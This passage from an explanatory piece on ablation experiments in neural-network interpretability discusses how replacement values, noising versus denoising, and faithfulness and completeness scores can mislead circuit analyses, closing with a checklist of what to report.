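In the chain, removing both units does no more damage than removing one, so the interaction is positive. In the parallel circuit with C already removed, A and B can replace each other, so the interaction is negative. If C is intact, the interaction is 0, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that A and B are unrelated.

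The chain and the disinhibition circuit both have an interaction of +1, but the score with both units removed is 0 in the chain and 1 in the disinhibition circuit. Reporting only the interaction therefore leaves out the evidence of a paradoxical lesion effect, so it is better to publish all four scores.

The replacement value affects interactions as well. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, studied this for the inputs of a network, such as the parts of an image, but the algebra is the same for units. In one of their examples, the output is

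f = w × (p − 2) × (q − 3)

with p = 3 and q = 4, so f = w. The right replacement values are 2 for p and 3 for q, because either one sets the output to zero. With these values, the interaction is w and each variable gets a Shapley value of w/2. Replacing both variables with 1 instead gives an interaction of w + 2w + w + 2w = 6w. The Shapley values become −w for p and 0 for q, although the function hasn't changed.

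Testing groups of units takes a lot of computation. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 trios and more than 17 million sets of four, and each set has to be tested on many inputs. He and colleagues showed that testing every pair is feasible in a model of this size, but testing every larger set soon becomes infeasible, and testing only pairs would miss three interchangeable heads. An investigator can save work, as Gong and colleagues did, by testing other units only with the units already known to matter either intact or ablated.

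### Recording and restoring

Recording the other units while one is ablated takes little extra computation, because the computer calculates their activity anyway. The recordings distinguish the duplicate circuit from the backup circuit, and in a language model they show which later heads changed. The investigator can then test whether the change helped by repeating the ablation while holding those heads at their intact values, as Gong and colleagues did.

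A second addition is to restore signals as well as destroy them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, compare two procedures:

1. Noising runs the model on a normal input and replaces some activity with activity from an altered input. A unit matters if this spoils the answer.
2. Denoising runs the model on the altered input and puts back some activity from the normal one. A unit matters if this brings the answer back.

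Suppose a unit needs signals from both A and B, an arrangement Chen and colleagues call an AND gate. Spoiling either signal stops the unit, so noising finds both A and B. Restoring only one signal is not enough, so denoising may find neither. If either signal is enough (an OR gate), denoising finds both and noising may find neither. If the signals add up, each procedure finds both A and B. Comparing the two results can therefore show how the signals combine. Most circuit searches use only noising, so they tend to miss components that can replace one another.

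Restoring a signal is a kind of interchange intervention, so it also separates the duplicate circuit from the backup circuit. These are the results of the main options when x = 1, except in the last row:

| Experiment | Duplicate | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Remove any set of units and read the output | Same | Same |
| Record B in the intact circuit | On | Off |
| Cut only the connection from A to C | Behaviour survives | Behaviour fails |
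| Set x to 0 and restore B's activity from x = 1 | Output 1 | Output 0 |

Combining noising and denoising still fails to find A and B in the disinhibition circuit, because neither unit's value changes with the input. Finding out what they do requires setting them to a value they do not normally have, such as zero for A.

### Testing whether a circuit is enough

After identifying a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, as Rai and colleagues did. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs this with a second score, completeness, which tests what the model can do without the circuit. Both have the form

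score = (m − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀)

Here m₁ is the performance of the intact model and m₀ is its performance with everything ablated. m is the performance of the circuit alone when measuring faithfulness, and of the rest of the model when measuring completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

The two scores detect different omissions. In the parallel circuit, A alone has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because B and C can perform the task without it. Chen and colleagues show more generally that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains only one branch of each OR gate. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore discard backups.

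A circuit can pass both tests and still lack a component that the intact network needs. In the disinhibition circuit, C alone has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0 under zero ablation, yet removing A from the intact network abolishes the behaviour. The faithfulness test does not detect this because it removes B along with A, so nothing is left to block the output.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports both kinds of test. The researchers replaced everything outside each circuit with averages, then checked that ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance. In early experiments, they had found it much easier to get good scores using values from other inputs instead of averages, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying on inspection.

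A circuit's score also needs a baseline. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit scored better than all 100. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the scores. But this test is easy to pass, because a random set rarely contains an unbroken path for the signal. Comparing a circuit with other plausible circuits is a stricter test.

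In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that harder comparison by testing whether the better of two equal-sized circuits also scored higher on faithfulness. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the intact model's. They judged which circuit was better by its answers on new prompts, usually by how often these matched the intact model's answers. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in pretrained language models, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. These figures are for ablations that used replacement values from other inputs.

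Most of these mistakes were small, with the chosen circuit worse by only one or two percentage points on average. Some may simply reflect the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers. In one task, where the model must complete a year with a later one, Geng and colleagues made circuits by swapping some connections of a published circuit for others. The worse circuit scored as more faithful in 4 per cent of pairs when ablation used values from other inputs, and in 53 per cent when it used zero. The zero-ablation errors were also much larger, with the chosen circuit worse by 26 points on average.

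Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to "context distortion". The units inside a circuit normally receive signals from outside it, and the test replaces those signals. A circuit may then score well because it works with the replacements, not because the intact model uses it. To check this, they selected 100 errors that also occurred on new prompts and restored some of the intact model's outside signals to the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases. In 60 of those, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of outside connections was enough.

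The 96 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Geng and colleagues tried up to 50 restorations per case and a pair has only two possible rankings. But a restoration counted only if it also worked on new prompts, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Their standard for judging which circuit is better also replaces signals from outside the circuit with values from other inputs, so it cannot show directly which circuit the intact model uses.

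### Other behaviours and other seeds

An ablation that harms one behaviour may also harm many others. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, suggests dividing a unit's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of its effects on the target and on several control behaviours. A result near 1 means the effect is specific to the target.

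Removing a unit can cause specific damage even if the unit is not specialised. In the uneven version of the four-structure network, removing A lowers M's activity by 3 and N's by 1. A therefore has a specificity of 0.75 for M, although it sends both structures the same kind of uninformative excitation.

Barez and colleagues also recommend repeating an analysis with different seeds and measuring how well the results agree. Researchers should say whether the seeds varied the search or the training of the models. Neither kind of repetition can distinguish the duplicate circuit from the backup circuit if researchers only remove units. If they also record activity or cut a connection, new training runs could show how often each wiring develops.

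### What to report

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely, because a circuit is only optimal relative to a set of prompts, a form of ablation and a score. For an ablation study, a useful report would include:

- the inputs, the score and its raw values before and after each ablation
- the units or connections ablated, the replacement value and the inputs it came from
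- the spread across inputs, including the worst cases, since Miller and colleagues found that a circuit that matched the model on average failed on many single prompts
- every combination tested, including those with no effect
- results for random sets of the same size
- the number of trained models and the number of searches on each

With these details, a reader can work out which wirings the result leaves open:

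| Result | Compatible wirings | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating A has no effect | A has no path to the output; another unit does the same work; a backup takes over; A is constant and the replacement is its average | The network can do without A's normal activity on these inputs, with this replacement value and everything else in place |
| Ablating A has a large effect | A passes on the signal; A keeps a blocker off; the replacement value misleads later units | The behaviour is sensitive to this change in A while everything else is in place |
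| Ablating B as well restores the behaviour | B blocks the behaviour when A is missing; A and B offset each other | The network can produce the behaviour without A and B, and the first loss depended on B |
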